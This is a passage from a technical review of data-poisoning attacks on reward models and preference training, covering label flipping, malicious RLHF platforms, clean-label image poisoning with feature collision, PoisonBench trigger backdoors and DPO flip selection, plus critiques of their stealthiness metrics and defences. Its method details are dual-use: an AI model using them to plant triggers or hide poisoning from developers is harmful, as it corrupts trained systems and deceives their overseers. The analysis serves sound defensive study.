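The Safety average may also understate how much the reward model has worsened. At 5%, the 1B model ranks 152 fewer of the 740 pairs correctly than before. If all of these losses were on pairs where it should have preferred a refusal, its accuracy on those pairs fell by 31 points. The fall was larger if it also gained some pairs with harmless questions.

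Even a clear fall in the Safety score is apparent only in comparison with an unpoisoned model. With 5% poison, the 1B model scores 71.8%, higher than the 69.2% that Lambert and colleagues measured for Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct, which is not known to be poisoned. With 0.5% poison, it scores about the same as the much larger Tulu 2 DPO 70B. A developer who had trained on 100,000 safety pairs would probably expect better than 72%, but might well accept 83%.

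### When the wrong section falls

Which score falls doesn't reliably show what an attack was meant to damage. Reward-based selection was meant to damage safety, yet at 5% it reduced Chat to 57.5% and 54.5%, not far above guessing. At 1%, the 3B model had lost 7.6 points on Chat and only 1.9 on Safety, so the attack was visible earlier in Chat.

Shi and colleagues got a stranger result when they had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs and flipped labels by its ranking. At a poison rate of 5%, the 1B model's Chat score fell by 12.6 points and its Safety score by 0.4. Perhaps the pairs that either model scores furthest apart are those in which one response is better in every way. Flipping their labels would then teach a general preference for poor answers.

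Random flips seem to have lowered Chat scores as well. Shi and colleagues describe their effect as "minimal change in both metrics", which is true of Safety, but at 5%, Chat is 5.3 points lower in the 1B model and 4.5 points lower in the 3B model. Chat has only 358 pairs, so the first fall is just over two standard errors and the second just under. However, both scores are more than four points below the lowest of the ten models trained on randomly thinned data, so the fall is probably real.

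This seems to conflict with the finding that random flips hardly affect clean accuracy. One difference is that the training data here consist entirely of safety pairs, and the reward model's ability to judge ordinary chat is a by-product. That ability may be easier to disturb than the skill most of the labels reinforce. Wu also found that reward models rely more on length as random swaps increase, which could lower accuracy on some kinds of pair and not on others.

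Shi and colleagues don't report accuracy on held-out pairs from their own datasets, so it remains unknown whether a developer's usual test would have caught the attack. They also don't train policies with the poisoned reward models, so they don't show how much more harmful a policy becomes when its reward model loses nine points on Safety. Rando and Tramèr needed ten times more poison to corrupt their policies than to corrupt their reward models, which is a reason not to assume a large increase in harm.

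### A training platform that flips labels

In *SAFER*, the attacker needs access to a reward model's internals. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) consider an attacker who supplies the training software. Many developers use ready-made RLHF tools, and a malicious tool could flip labels after the developer has handed over clean data.

In Entezami and Naseh's scenario, the user wants a model that produces less hate speech. The platform contains a classifier that finds the preference pairs about hate speech and flips the labels on some or all of them. Entezami and Naseh assembled 6,192 pairs from HH-RLHF, and 1,548 of them, a quarter, concerned hate speech. They trained two small reward models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, and measured accuracy on the HH-RLHF test set.

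| Hate-speech pairs flipped | Poison rate (share of all pairs) | DistilBERT accuracy | GPT-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 65.74% | 66.65% |
| 387 | 6.3% | 63.66% | 65.61% |
| 774 | 12.5% | 62.67% | 66.00% |
| 1,161 | 18.8% | 59.90% | 63.01% |
| 1,548 | 25% | 59.08% | 63.36% |

Entezami and Naseh don't state the number of test pairs. If they used the roughly 2,300 harmlessness pairs, a drop in accuracy has to be larger than about 2.8 points to exceed two standard errors. DistilBERT's drop first exceeds 2.8 points at 12.5% poisoning, and GPT-2's at 18.8%. DistilBERT's accuracy also falls at every step, which would happen only once in 120 times if the five values were in random order, so its decline probably begins at or below 6.3%.

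These rates are far higher than the 0.5% in *SAFER*, yet the losses are smaller. The models and data differ too much for a direct comparison, but the choice of test is one likely reason for the smaller losses. The HH-RLHF test covers many kinds of conversation, and Entezami and Naseh found only 344 samples about hate speech in it. If these are 344 pairs out of 2,300, even reversing all of DistilBERT's judgments on them would lower its accuracy by only 4.7 points. It lost 6.7, so the flips must also have damaged its judgment of other pairs, which is plausible in a dataset this small with a quarter of its labels reversed.

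There is less evidence about the policy. Entezami and Naseh trained three sizes of GPT-2 with PPO and scored the responses with the unpoisoned reward model. The score distributions generally shift lower after training with a poisoned reward model, and Entezami and Naseh see a significant change even when the platform flips only a quarter of the hate-speech pairs. The largest policy fits this pattern less clearly, because its scores move towards zero, which they interpret as lower quality. They present the scores only as plots, without averages or a count of hateful responses, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

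Another of their comparisons is weak evidence. They plot the scores that the poisoned and unpoisoned reward models give to texts related to hate speech, find that the poisoned models score them higher, and infer that these models encourage such texts. But the scores of two separately trained models can differ by a constant that doesn't affect how either model ranks responses. To support the inference, they would need to compare the gap between each model's scores for a hateful and a harmless response to the same prompt.

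A malicious platform could also misreport accuracy. A developer who suspected the platform would have to test the reward model with other software.

### Few poisoning studies report a leaderboard score

Among the poisoning studies described so far, only *SAFER* compares poisoned and unpoisoned reward models on a public leaderboard, and it reports scores for just two of the leaderboard's five sections. The only other leaderboard result comes from outside researchers, who tested Rando and Tramèr's released model but not its unpoisoned counterpart.

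| Study | Accuracy on held-out data | Public leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| *BadGPT* | Film reviews | None |
| Rando and Tramèr | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | None in the paper; RewardBench 2 in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* |
| Wang and colleagues | PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF | None |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | HH-RLHF, helpfulness, and SHP | None |
| Entezami and Naseh | HH-RLHF | None |
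| Shi and colleagues | Not reported | RewardBench, Safety and Chat |

The three studies from 2023 could not have used RewardBench, which appeared in March 2024. Baumgärtner and colleagues published only weeks after it.

Other studies evaluate the policy rather than the reward model. *PoisonBench* (2024) compares policies trained on poisoned preference data with clean policies trained under the same settings. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) uses an unpoisoned reward model and GPT-4 to rate poisoned policies' responses to 200 prompts. A policy's benchmark score can even rise after poisoned training, as it did in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*.

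## Attacks that promote one chosen outcome or image

The attacks on length and safety change how a reward model ranks a whole class of responses. An attacker may have a much narrower goal, such as raising the score of one product or of pictures of one kind of fruit. The brand attack on Coca Cola and others was also narrow and barely changed clean accuracy, but it needed text written by the attacker. Two other studies reach narrow targets without such text, one by flipping labels and the other using only honest labels.

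### Choosing which labels to flip

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, assume an attacker who can flip a limited number of labels but can't change or add anything else. The attacker tries to promote or demote one chosen "outcome", which can be anything people compare. A company might promote its own product or demote a competitor's, and a malicious annotator might demote a chatbot's answers about vaccines.

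The experiments covered four domains: chatbot safety, with a reward model built on LLaMA-7B; control of robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo; control in Atari games, where the reward model has to work from screen images; and product recommendation, with data from Amazon.

In all four, a promotion attack's success rate is the probability that the reward model scores the target at least as high as another, randomly drawn outcome. A target of average quality would reach about 50% without any attack, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the rate before the attack. In MuJoCo, one variant of the attack failed and left the success rate near zero, so the targets there presumably started near the bottom of the reward model's ranking.

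Wu and colleagues compare two ways of choosing the labels. The gradient-based method estimates how much a small change to each label would help the attacker, whose goal it expresses as

goal = target's score − average score of the other outcomes

Labels affect this goal only through the weights that the reward model learns from them. To estimate that effect, the attacker treats each label as a number that can vary continuously and calculates

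change in weights per change in labels = −H⁻¹ × J

where H holds the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights, and J describes how each label changes the slope of the loss. The attacker doesn't know the random starting weights, so they average the estimates over several networks with different ones, then flip the labels with the largest effects.

The problem is the size of H, which has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 49 quintillion entries. Approximations exist, but one took around 12 hours to compute a single Atari attack and worked poorly. Compressing each screen image to 20 numbers beforehand worked much better.

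Selecting pairs by distance avoids the calculation. The attacker finds the outcomes most similar to the target and flips labels on pairs that contain them. In a promotion attack, the useful flips are in pairs where a similar outcome lost. A reward model that learns to score these outcomes highly will tend to score the target highly too. Distance can be the difference between two images' pixels, two texts' embeddings, or the scores a reward model gives two outcomes.

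The better method depends on the setting. The gradient-based method did better in MuJoCo once the attacker could flip more labels, the two were about equal for promotion in Atari, and the distance-based method was clearly better on Amazon data with a neural network. Only the distance-based method was practical for the language model. It is also more worrying, because an annotator could apply it by eye, preferring whatever looks like the target.

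### What 100% success at 0.3% means

| Domain | Poison rate (share of training pairs) | Success of the best attack | Loss of clean accuracy, in the paper's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety | 0.3% | Nearly 100% | "small" |
| MuJoCo, demotion in the Hopper environment | 1% | Nearly 100% | "small" |
| Amazon, neural network | 1% | 60% to 70% | "small" |
| Amazon, neural network | 5% | 100% | "small" |
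| Amazon, linear model | 10% | 100% | "minimal" |
| Atari, promotion | 5% | Nearly 50% | "small" |

In the most extreme result, from chatbot safety, the poisoned reward model scores the target above practically any other outcome drawn at random. The paper's abstract gives the rate as 100% and the introduction as nearly 100%. This rate measures the reward model's scores, not what a chatbot writes, although Wu and colleagues also report a significant effect on policies trained with the poisoned reward model.

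The definition has a gap for chatbots because it allows the rival outcomes to be responses to other prompts, whereas training on preference pairs only compares responses to the same prompt. A reward model could raise its scores for every response to one prompt without changing any ranking that a policy learns from. The target would then beat most random rivals but still lose to a better answer to its own prompt. The effect on policies suggests that the poisoning did more than raise all the scores for one prompt.

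The percentages also don't show how many labels the attacker has to flip. The safety dataset has about 330,000 question-answer pairs, so 0.3% would be roughly 1,000 flips if the reward model was trained on all of it. On Amazon, 5% of 4,500 pairs is 225 flips, and in MuJoCo, 1% of at most 1,250 pairs is about a dozen. The most extreme result, at 0.3%, may therefore require the most flips. A large dataset probably also helps the attacker because it contains more examples that closely resemble any given target.

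Still, one person could flip 1,000 labels. The safety dataset had 70 annotators, so the average annotator supplied 1.4% of the labels, almost five times as many as the attack needs. That annotator would see only a small part of the data, while the attacker in the main experiments could choose from all of it. When Wu and colleagues limited how much of the data the attacker could see in MuJoCo and Atari, the attack's success fell fairly slowly, but they didn't repeat this test for chatbot safety.

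### Clean accuracy without numbers

Wu and colleagues plot clean accuracy against the poison rate in each domain but state values only for the two unpoisoned Amazon models, 91.5% for the linear model and 92.3% for the neural network. They describe the poisoned models' clean accuracy only in words, shown in the table.

"Small" is hard to interpret because *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* uses a lenient standard. Its first version, from February 2024, called an attack stealthy if test accuracy did not significantly degrade. The October 2024 revision adds that a fall of more than 10% need not make anyone doubt the data, since people disagree so much about preferences. This is reasonable for a developer who has no unpoisoned model to compare with, but by that standard a fall of three or four points would count as small, even though it could easily be a visible trace as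 defined here.

A rough calculation gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose the attack reverses the reward model's verdicts on test pairs that resemble the flipped ones and changes nothing else. Those test pairs are about as common in the test set as the flips are in the training data, so with a poison rate r and an unpoisoned accuracy A,

fall in clean accuracy = r × (2A − 1)

For the Amazon neural network, this gives a fall in clean accuracy of 0.8 points at a poison rate of 1%, 4.2 at 5% and 8.5 at 10%. With 500 test pairs, two standard errors is about 3.4 points, so the fall would be too small to confirm at 1% but could be detectable at 5%, the rate at which the attack reaches 100% success. The real fall is smaller if the model only partly learns the flips, and larger if the flips also affect how it judges less similar pairs.

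In chatbot safety, Wang and colleagues measured an unpoisoned accuracy of about 70% on PKU-SafeRLHF. From that baseline, a poison rate of 0.3% would be expected to lower accuracy by only 0.12 percentage points, too little to detect with any test set in these studies. The written results therefore don't establish a detectable drop in clean accuracy in any domain, but they don't rule one out at the higher poison rates.

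### Four defences against flipped labels

Wu and colleagues tried four existing defences:

- Spectral anomaly detection removes training pairs with unusual features.
- Loss filtering trains a reward model, discards the pairs with the highest loss and trains again.
- Meta-Sift searches for a subset of the data that looks clean. It was too slow to use on the language model.
- ALIBI adds random noise to the labels and corrects for it statistically, so that no single label has much influence.

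None of the three defenses that could be run on the language model made a significant difference to the attack, even though it had flipped only 0.3% of the labels. In MuJoCo, ALIBI helped in two of three environments, while spectral detection and loss filtering mostly did little. In Atari, loss filtering did nearly as well as ALIBI, but neither helped much once the poison rate reached 10%. ALIBI's best results were on Amazon data, where it cut the success of an attack with a 10% poison rate from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion.

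Loss filtering failed even though the test favoured the defender. The filter discards one and a half times as many pairs as the attacker flipped, and a real developer would not know how many were flipped. A likely reason for the failure is that honest pairs can also have a high loss. If a reward model contradicts three in ten honest labels, there are many such pairs, and they can easily make up the 0.45% of the data that the filter discards.

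The defence results cover only attack success, so we don't know how much clean accuracy a developer would lose by using ALIBI. Adding noise to labels usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

Wu and colleagues are more hopeful about changing how developers collect the data. They recommend hiring many annotators, having each label only a little, and taking a majority vote on every pair. Four malicious annotators among the 70 could corrupt nearly 6% of the safety dataset. If three randomly chosen annotators voted on each pair, those four would hold a majority on only about 0.7% of pairs. That is still more than 0.3%, and one malicious vote can also decide any pair on which two honest annotators disagree.

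### Poisoned images with honest labels

Majority voting does not stop an attack if the honest majority gives the label the attacker wants. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) built such an attack, BadReward, on models that generate images from text. Each attack links an ordinary word or phrase in the prompt to a visual concept, so that a request for fruit, for example, produces strawberries. In their main "clean-label" version, the attacker only submits pairs of images, and other people choose between them.

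The attack relies on feature collision, in which two images that look quite different to people have nearly the same features. Features are the list of numbers that an encoder produces from an image. Many image reward models use a ready-made encoder, such as OpenAI's CLIP. Developers keep the encoder fixed and train only a small network that turns the features into a score.

The attacker starts with a good picture of fruit without strawberries. They alter its pixels slightly, until its features are close to those of a picture with strawberries, and submit it together with a visibly worse picture. Annotators correctly label the better picture as preferred. But the reward model works from the features, so it learns to reward strawberries whenever a prompt mentions fruit.

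Duan and colleagues tested this with human annotators, using 120 pairs of images and three annotators per pair. The majority preferred the altered image in 91.7% of pairs and flagged only one image as anomalous. The study was small, but it supports the claim that the labels would be honest. The attacker must also know which encoder the reward model uses and be able to get their images into the labelling process, which the study assumes. These requirements are harder to meet.

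### Poison rates and attack success

The unpoisoned data were 44,900 image preference pairs from the company Rapidata. In a preliminary test, Duan and colleagues let the attacker set the labels and varied the poison rate from 0.5% to 2.5%. The reward model preferred strawberries more consistently as the rate rose, and did so close to 100% of the time at 2%. They used 2% in all later experiments, which is about 900 pairs if the rate is a percentage of the unpoisoned dataset.

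The next table gives results for the clean-label attack. The reward model columns show how often each model scores an image with the concept above one without it, for prompts that contain the trigger. The last two columns show how often two image generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, produce the concept. Duan and colleagues trained both generators with GRPO, an algorithm related to PPO that compares several outputs for the same prompt. Each cell gives the rate without poison, then the rate with it.

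| Trigger and concept | CLIP-based reward model | ImageReward | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "traffic accident", blood | 25.8% → 97.6% | 7.8% → 89.8% | 3.1% → 60.9% | 4.7% → 92.6% |
| "attractive lady", black skin | 43.7% → 96.8% | 35.2% → 98.4% | 2.3% → 52.4% | 1.6% → 67.6% |
| "CEO", baldness | 49.2% → 95.3% | 34.9% → 94.5% | 4.8% → 62.5% | 9.4% → 64.8% |
| "fruit", strawberry | 55.5% → 100% | 52.3% → 98.4% | 9.4% → 85.9% | 6.3% → 89.8% |
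| "cat", anime style | 45.3% → 91.4% | 38.2% → 88.3% | 3.9% → 53.1% | 0.0% → 2.0% |
| "old", eyeglasses | 50.8% → 89.8% | 53.9% → 89.1% | 26.6% → 84.4% | 7.8% → 87.5% |

The attack corrupted both reward models for every goal, including blood, which the unpoisoned ImageReward model had scored lower 92% of the time. With DPO instead of GRPO, the highest rate for any goal was 96.9%.

The attack failed only on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with anime cats. Before the attack, none of the model's 256 test images had the anime style, so GRPO had almost nothing to reinforce. Baumgärtner and colleagues' attacks on text failed in much the same way when the policy rarely mentioned the target.

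### What stands in for clean accuracy

In the main paper, Duan and colleagues don't report how well the poisoned reward models predict human preferences on ordinary held-out pairs. They measure the quality of the generators' images on 1,920 ordinary prompts and 1,920 prompts with triggers. They use CLIPScore, which rates how well an image matches its prompt, and PickScore, which is itself a reward model trained on human preferences.

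| Prompts | Measure | SDXL, without and with poison | Stable Diffusion 3.5, without and with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | CLIPScore | 28.65 → 28.84 | 29.05 → 28.92 |
| Ordinary | PickScore | 22.77 → 22.80 | 22.83 → 22.71 |
| With triggers | CLIPScore | 28.41 → 26.85 | 29.00 → 28.14 |
| With triggers | PickScore | 22.81 → 21.37 | 22.80 → 21.59 |

On ordinary prompts, the scores change by at most 0.6%. With triggers they fall by 3.0% to 6.3%, which Duan and colleagues call moderate.

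These figures are a weak substitute for clean accuracy. The generator could already make good pictures before GRPO began, so it may keep making them even if its reward model has become worse at ranking them. The poisoned models may also have been compared with the wrong baseline. They improved slightly on a third measure, which compares the images with a reference set from the generator Flux. Duan and colleagues attribute this to preference training on data that contain many Flux images, which suggests that the unpoisoned generators had no such training. If training on clean preference data would have raised PickScore, an unchanged score means that the poisoned models did worse than they would have with clean data.

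Checks on the data did little better. Duan and colleagues tested six statistical detectors on the poisoned pairs. The best found 23.8% of them at a threshold that also flagged 5% of the honest pairs. A developer who used it on this dataset would discard about 2,200 honest pairs to remove about 210 poisoned ones, and the poison rate would fall only from 2% to 1.6%. Detectors that used an unpoisoned reward model's scores found at most 8.6% of the poisoned pairs.

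Filtering the finished images worked for only one of the six concepts. The Q16 filter reduced the share of images with blood from 62.1% to 3.9%, but it rejected three-quarters of all images for that goal. Neither of the two filters tested reduced any of the other five concepts by more than 2.7 percentage points, and safety filters aren't designed to block harmless ones such as strawberries.

### Why most test pairs are unaffected

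Both attacks keep q, the share of test pairs that involve the target, very small. With flipped labels, q is roughly the share of pairs that contain a close lookalike of the target. BadReward's condition is stricter, because the prompt must contain the trigger and exactly one of the two images must show the concept. If 1% of test prompts mention fruit, and half of those pairs have strawberries in just one image, q is 0.5%.

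The attacks differ in how much they lower accuracy within that share. Flipped labels contradict real preferences, so accuracy on the affected pairs can fall from 70% to 30%. If people don't care whether a picture of fruit includes strawberries, a reward model that always prefers them is right half the time, and accuracy falls only from 70% to 50%. With a q of 0.5%, clean accuracy would then drop by 0.1 points, half as much as with flipped labels. A planted preference for blood would lower accuracy more than one for strawberries if annotators dislike blood as much as the unpoisoned reward models did, because it would usually be wrong.

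BadReward's triggers are everyday words, like "How" in the backdoor version of RankPoison, so a developer could again check accuracy separately for prompts that share a word, but would need a large test set. With 10,000 pairs, the fruit group in this example would have 100, and even a 10-point drop in its accuracy would be only about 1.5 standard errors of the difference.

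## Attacks on preference training without a separate reward model

Most of the attacks described so far corrupt a reward model, which a developer can test on held-out pairs. Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs, usually with DPO. *PoisonBench* (ICML 2025) poisons 22 language models, mainly through this kind of training. Its main results don't include reward-model accuracy, so the figures there are not clean accuracies. The stealthiness score is easy to mistake for one because it usually exceeds 97%.

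### The reward inside a DPO policy

PPO looks for the policy that earns the highest scores after subtracting the penalty β · log(p / p₀), where p and p₀ are again the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give to a response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem. For any given reward, the best policy gives each response the probability

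p = p₀ × exp(score / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

score = β · log(p / p₀) + β · log Z

Z depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Their difference therefore depends only on the policy and its starting model. DPO scores each response as β · log(p / p₀), puts the two scores into the usual loss, log(1 + exp(b − a)), and adjusts the policy to lower the loss. Rafailov and colleagues call this score an implicit reward.

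Before training, p equals p₀, so every response has an implicit reward of zero. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the chosen response 20 times as likely as before and the rejected one a fifth as likely. The implicit rewards are then 0.30 and −0.16. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap of 0.46 gives a 61% probability that people prefer the chosen response.

A DPO policy therefore also has a clean accuracy, which is the share of unmodified held-out pairs on which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. Measuring it takes no extra training. In *TPO*, a study of DPO under shifting data, Jian and Yang (2026) flip 10% to 40% of the training labels and test on pairs with the original labels. A poisoned policy's clean accuracy would still need to be compared with that of an unpoisoned DPO policy, since the implicit reward may generalize poorly to unfamiliar data, as *On the Limited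 Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) explains.

Some DPO studies use "clean accuracy" for a measure that doesn't involve preference pairs. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) attack models that answer questions about images. They imperceptibly alter a few training images so that the model, for instance, mistakes Donald Trump for Joe Biden. With 2% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeds up to 98% of the time. Their clean accuracy is the share of ordinary held-out images, such as photographs of Biden, for which the model writes the correct answer.

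### Two kinds of planted behaviour

*PoisonBench* covers two attacks, both triggered by "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt. They poison only the preference data and leave the earlier fine-tuning stage clean.

Content injection makes the policy mention a particular entity (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration). The researchers added the trigger to the prompt and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, work the entity into the chosen response. They did this to about 4,800 of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF (3%).

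These pairs hardly conflict with the honest ones. ArmoRM, an open reward model, gives the Tesla rewrites an average score of 59.5, compared with 60.6 for the originals and 55.3 for the rejected responses. No one measured clean accuracy, but it would probably have changed little, because the attacker still mostly ranks a better response above a worse one, as in the brand attack by Baumgärtner and colleagues.

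Alignment deterioration makes the policy worse in one respect when the trigger is present. It uses UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings of each response for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. The attacker flips the labels on 3,098 of the 61,966 training pairs (5%) and adds the trigger to their prompts. The attacker chooses pairs whose responses are about equally good overall but differ sharply in the targeted respect. In the helpfulness attack, the responses labeled as preferred after the flip have an average helpfulness rating of 2.4, against 4.3 for the others, while their overall ratings are almost the same (14.2 and 14.4).

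### What the stealthiness score measures

For content injection, let f be the share of a policy's answers that mention the entity. The two measures are

attack success = f(poisoned policy, with trigger) − f(clean policy)

stealthiness score = 1 − |f(poisoned policy, without trigger) − f(clean policy)|

The clean policy is trained the same way, but on unpoisoned data. For alignment deterioration, ArmoRM's average rating for the targeted quality replaces f. Attack success is then the clean policy's rating minus the poisoned policy's rating with the trigger.

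When the trigger is present, a version of Qwen-1.5-14b, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, poisoned to mention Starbucks does so in 8,340 of its 8,552 answers, or 97.52%. The clean policy never mentions Starbucks, so attack success is 97.52. Without the trigger, the poisoned policy mentions Starbucks in about 32 answers, or 0.37%, which gives a stealthiness score of 99.63.

The 22 models differ greatly in how well the attack works, but much less in stealthiness. The table gives averages over the four entities for seven of the models.

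| Model | Attack success | Stealthiness score | Lowest stealthiness for one entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-14b | 81.90 | 99.32 | 98.75 (immigration) |
| Qwen-2.5-14b | 78.27 | 99.88 | 99.75 (Tesla) |
| Llama-2-7b | 66.87 | 97.93 | 96.33 (immigration) |
| Llama-3-8b | 42.52 | 99.68 | 99.53 (Tesla) |
| Llama-2-13b | 11.97 | 92.77 | 83.76 (Starbucks) |
| Phi-2 | 3.59 | 97.31 | 93.05 (immigration) |
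| Yi-1.5-9b | 0.67 | 99.43 | 98.59 (Trump) |

Of the 22 models, Qwen-1.5-14b has the highest average attack success and Yi-1.5-9b the lowest. The paper's text gives the highest average attack success as 81.34, but that figure is the product of average attack success and average stealthiness score. Only Llama-2-13b has an average stealthiness score below 97.

A high stealthiness score is easy to get because the clean policies almost never mention the entities. Starbucks typically appears in zero to three of their 8,552 answers. A poisoned policy could mention it in 85 ordinary answers and still score 99. The smallest Qwen-2.5 model scores 97.50 for Starbucks, which means about 214 mentions without the trigger, compared with none from the clean policy.

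Llama-2-13b is the clearest exception. Its score of 83.76 for Starbucks means that about one in six answers mentions the company even without the trigger. Someone who read ten of these answers at random would have about an 83% chance of seeing at least one mention. The trigger raises the rate only from 16% to 25%, so this is closer to a general tendency to mention Starbucks than to a backdoor.

An attack that fails completely also gets a high stealthiness score, because a policy that learned nothing from the poisoned data behaves like a clean one. In weak attacks, much of the measured success isn't due to the trigger. The poisoned Yi-1.5-9b mentions Trump more often than its clean counterpart by 1.77 points when the trigger is present and by 1.41 points when it is absent.

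A low attack success score is not good evidence that a model is robust, because the score can depend heavily on the trigger. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, attack success is 5.61 with "What do you think?" as the trigger, 93.62 with "energy saving mode" and 96.57 with SUDO. The stealthiness score is at least 99.5 in all three cases. An odd phrase is easier to tell apart from ordinary prompts, which helps the attack succeed and stay hidden.

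Alignment deterioration varies less between models. Average attack success ranges from 13.06 to 33.49, and average stealthiness from 98.59 to 99.71. The attack works best on helpfulness, where Llama-3.1-8b loses 57.7 of its 64.1 points when the trigger is present. It works worst on honesty, where no model loses more than 11.6 points.

These stealthiness scores are more informative than those for rare entities, because they compare a quality that every answer has. But they cover only the targeted quality, so a policy could lose some of its other abilities, or rank many held-out pairs wrongly, without affecting the score.

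### Signs of damage without the trigger

The clearest difference on ordinary prompts comes from a side experiment in which the researchers repeated the alignment attack on HH-RLHF with Llama-2-7b and compared DPO with four related algorithms.

| Algorithm | Helpfulness: attack success | Helpfulness: stealthiness | Harmlessness: attack success | Harmlessness: stealthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.20 | 87.68 | 22.72 | 99.31 |
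| IPO | 29.53 | 78.64 | 15.85 | 98.14 |
| rDPO | 37.74 | 91.07 | 19.43 | 99.10 |
| SimPO | 32.92 | 91.46 | 22.19 | 99.86 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.31 | 90.96 | 19.55 | 99.75 |

In the helpfulness attack in *PoisonBench*, the poisoned policies' ratings without the trigger differ from the clean policies' by 8.5 to 21.4 points. If the averages cover the whole HH-RLHF test set, sampling error would be less than one point, so the difference is almost certainly real. It is the closest result in the paper to a sign of poisoning when the trigger is absent, although it reflects answer quality rather than clean accuracy.

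The stealthiness score ignores the sign of the difference, so it doesn't show whether the ratings rose or fell. If they fell, which seems likelier, much of the attack's success is damage that occurs even without the trigger. The researchers call IPO the most resilient of the five because its attack success is lowest. But if its ratings fell, up to 21.4 of the 29.5 points it lost would be lost without the trigger too, which would make the IPO attack the easiest to notice.

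The same model has a helpfulness stealthiness of 99.80 on UltraFeedback. The contrast may arise because UltraFeedback's separate ratings let the attacker choose pairs of equal overall quality. HH-RLHF has only one label per pair, so flipping it is more likely to reward an answer that is worse overall.

The researchers also checked whether content injection has side effects. GPT-4o-mini compared the policies' answers to 100 prompts with the responses that people had preferred in HH-RLHF. The table shows how often it rated the policy's answer more helpful.

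| Model | Clean | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 63% | 75% | 63% | 67% | 70% |
| Llama-3-8b | 71% | 56% | 54% | 49% | 53% |
| Qwen-1.5-14b | 58% | 41% | 26% | 34% | 51% |

The prompts used to measure these win rates contained the trigger, so the results show a side effect of the active backdoor, not whether poisoning makes a policy worse in general. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would not see this effect. With 100 prompts, the standard error of a difference is about 7 points, so Phi-2's apparent gains could be chance. The drops for Llama-3-8b, and three of the four for Qwen-1.5-14b, exceed two standard errors.

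The Tesla attack on Llama-3-8b made the model mention Tesla in fewer than 6% of triggered answers, yet GPT-4o-mini found the poisoned policy's answer more helpful than the clean policy's on only 34% of prompts. Those mentions are too rare to explain the low figure. The poisoned pairs must have changed the answers in some other way, perhaps in length or style, since the rewritten responses are about a third longer than the originals. Repeating the comparison without the trigger would show whether ordinary answers changed as well.

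### How the effect grows with the poison rate

For three models and two entities, the researchers varied the share of poisoned pairs from 0.01% to 5%. They report a log-linear relationship between the poison rate r and the share f of answers that mention the entity. For Phi-2 and Tesla, the fitted line is

log f = 93.94 r − 7.22

With r written as a fraction, each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about 2.6. The fits have an R² of 0.89 or higher in five of the six cases, but they are much less convincing when checked against the main experiment, which used a poison rate of 3%.

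| Model and entity | Mentions predicted by the fit at 3% | Mentions measured at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, Tesla | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Phi-2, Trump | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3-8b, Tesla | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3-8b, Trump | 189% | 86.5% |
| Qwen-1.5-14b, Tesla | 6.5% | 64.8% |
| Qwen-1.5-14b, Trump | 71% | 83.3% |

One prediction is impossible and another is ten times too low. A share can't grow exponentially for long before it reaches 100%, so the formula can at best describe the early part of the curve.

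At very low poisoning rates, the researchers' formula doesn't support their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour substantially. At 0.1%, it predicts only 6% to 20% more mentions than with no poison. For an entity that the clean policy mentions five times in 8,552 answers, that is at most one extra mention. Most of the growth in mentions takes place between 1% and 5%.

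### Choosing the most damaging labels for DPO

When an attacker flips labels at random, many of the flips have little effect. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) use DPO's implicit reward to choose more effective flips. They use the same harmlessness pairs and the same kind of backdoor as Rando and Tramèr.

The attacker first trains a DPO policy on clean data. They then calculate the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses in every pair, and poison the pairs with the widest gaps. The reasoning comes from how DPO weighs its examples. The weight of a pair in each training step is proportional to

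1 / (1 + exp(a − b))

where a and b are the implicit rewards of the responses labelled as chosen and rejected. A pair that the policy ranks correctly by two points has a weight of 0.12. If an attacker flips the label, the weight rises to 0.88. Flipping the pairs that a clean policy is surest about therefore gives the attacker the most influence per label.

RankPoison's filter does the opposite to protect clean accuracy, but an attacker with a trigger has less need for such caution.

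Pathmanathan and colleagues measured harm on 200 test prompts by having GPT-4 rate the responses from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request) and by having an unpoisoned reward model score the responses with and without the trigger. A wide gap between the reward model's scores with and without the trigger indicates a strong backdoor. The preprint, *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, adds the reward gaps for two more models. The table shows the gaps after five passes through the data.

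| Poison rate (share of pairs) | Llama 2 7B: random | Llama 2 7B: selected | Mistral 7B: random | Mistral 7B: selected | Gemma 7B: random | Gemma 7B: selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.08 | 2.46 | 0.14 | 1.62 | −0.12 | 2.49 |
| 1% | 0.36 | 2.95 | 0.58 | 4.57 | 1.80 | 5.00 |
| 4% | 3.02 | 5.55 | 3.01 | 6.22 | 5.25 | 5.98 |
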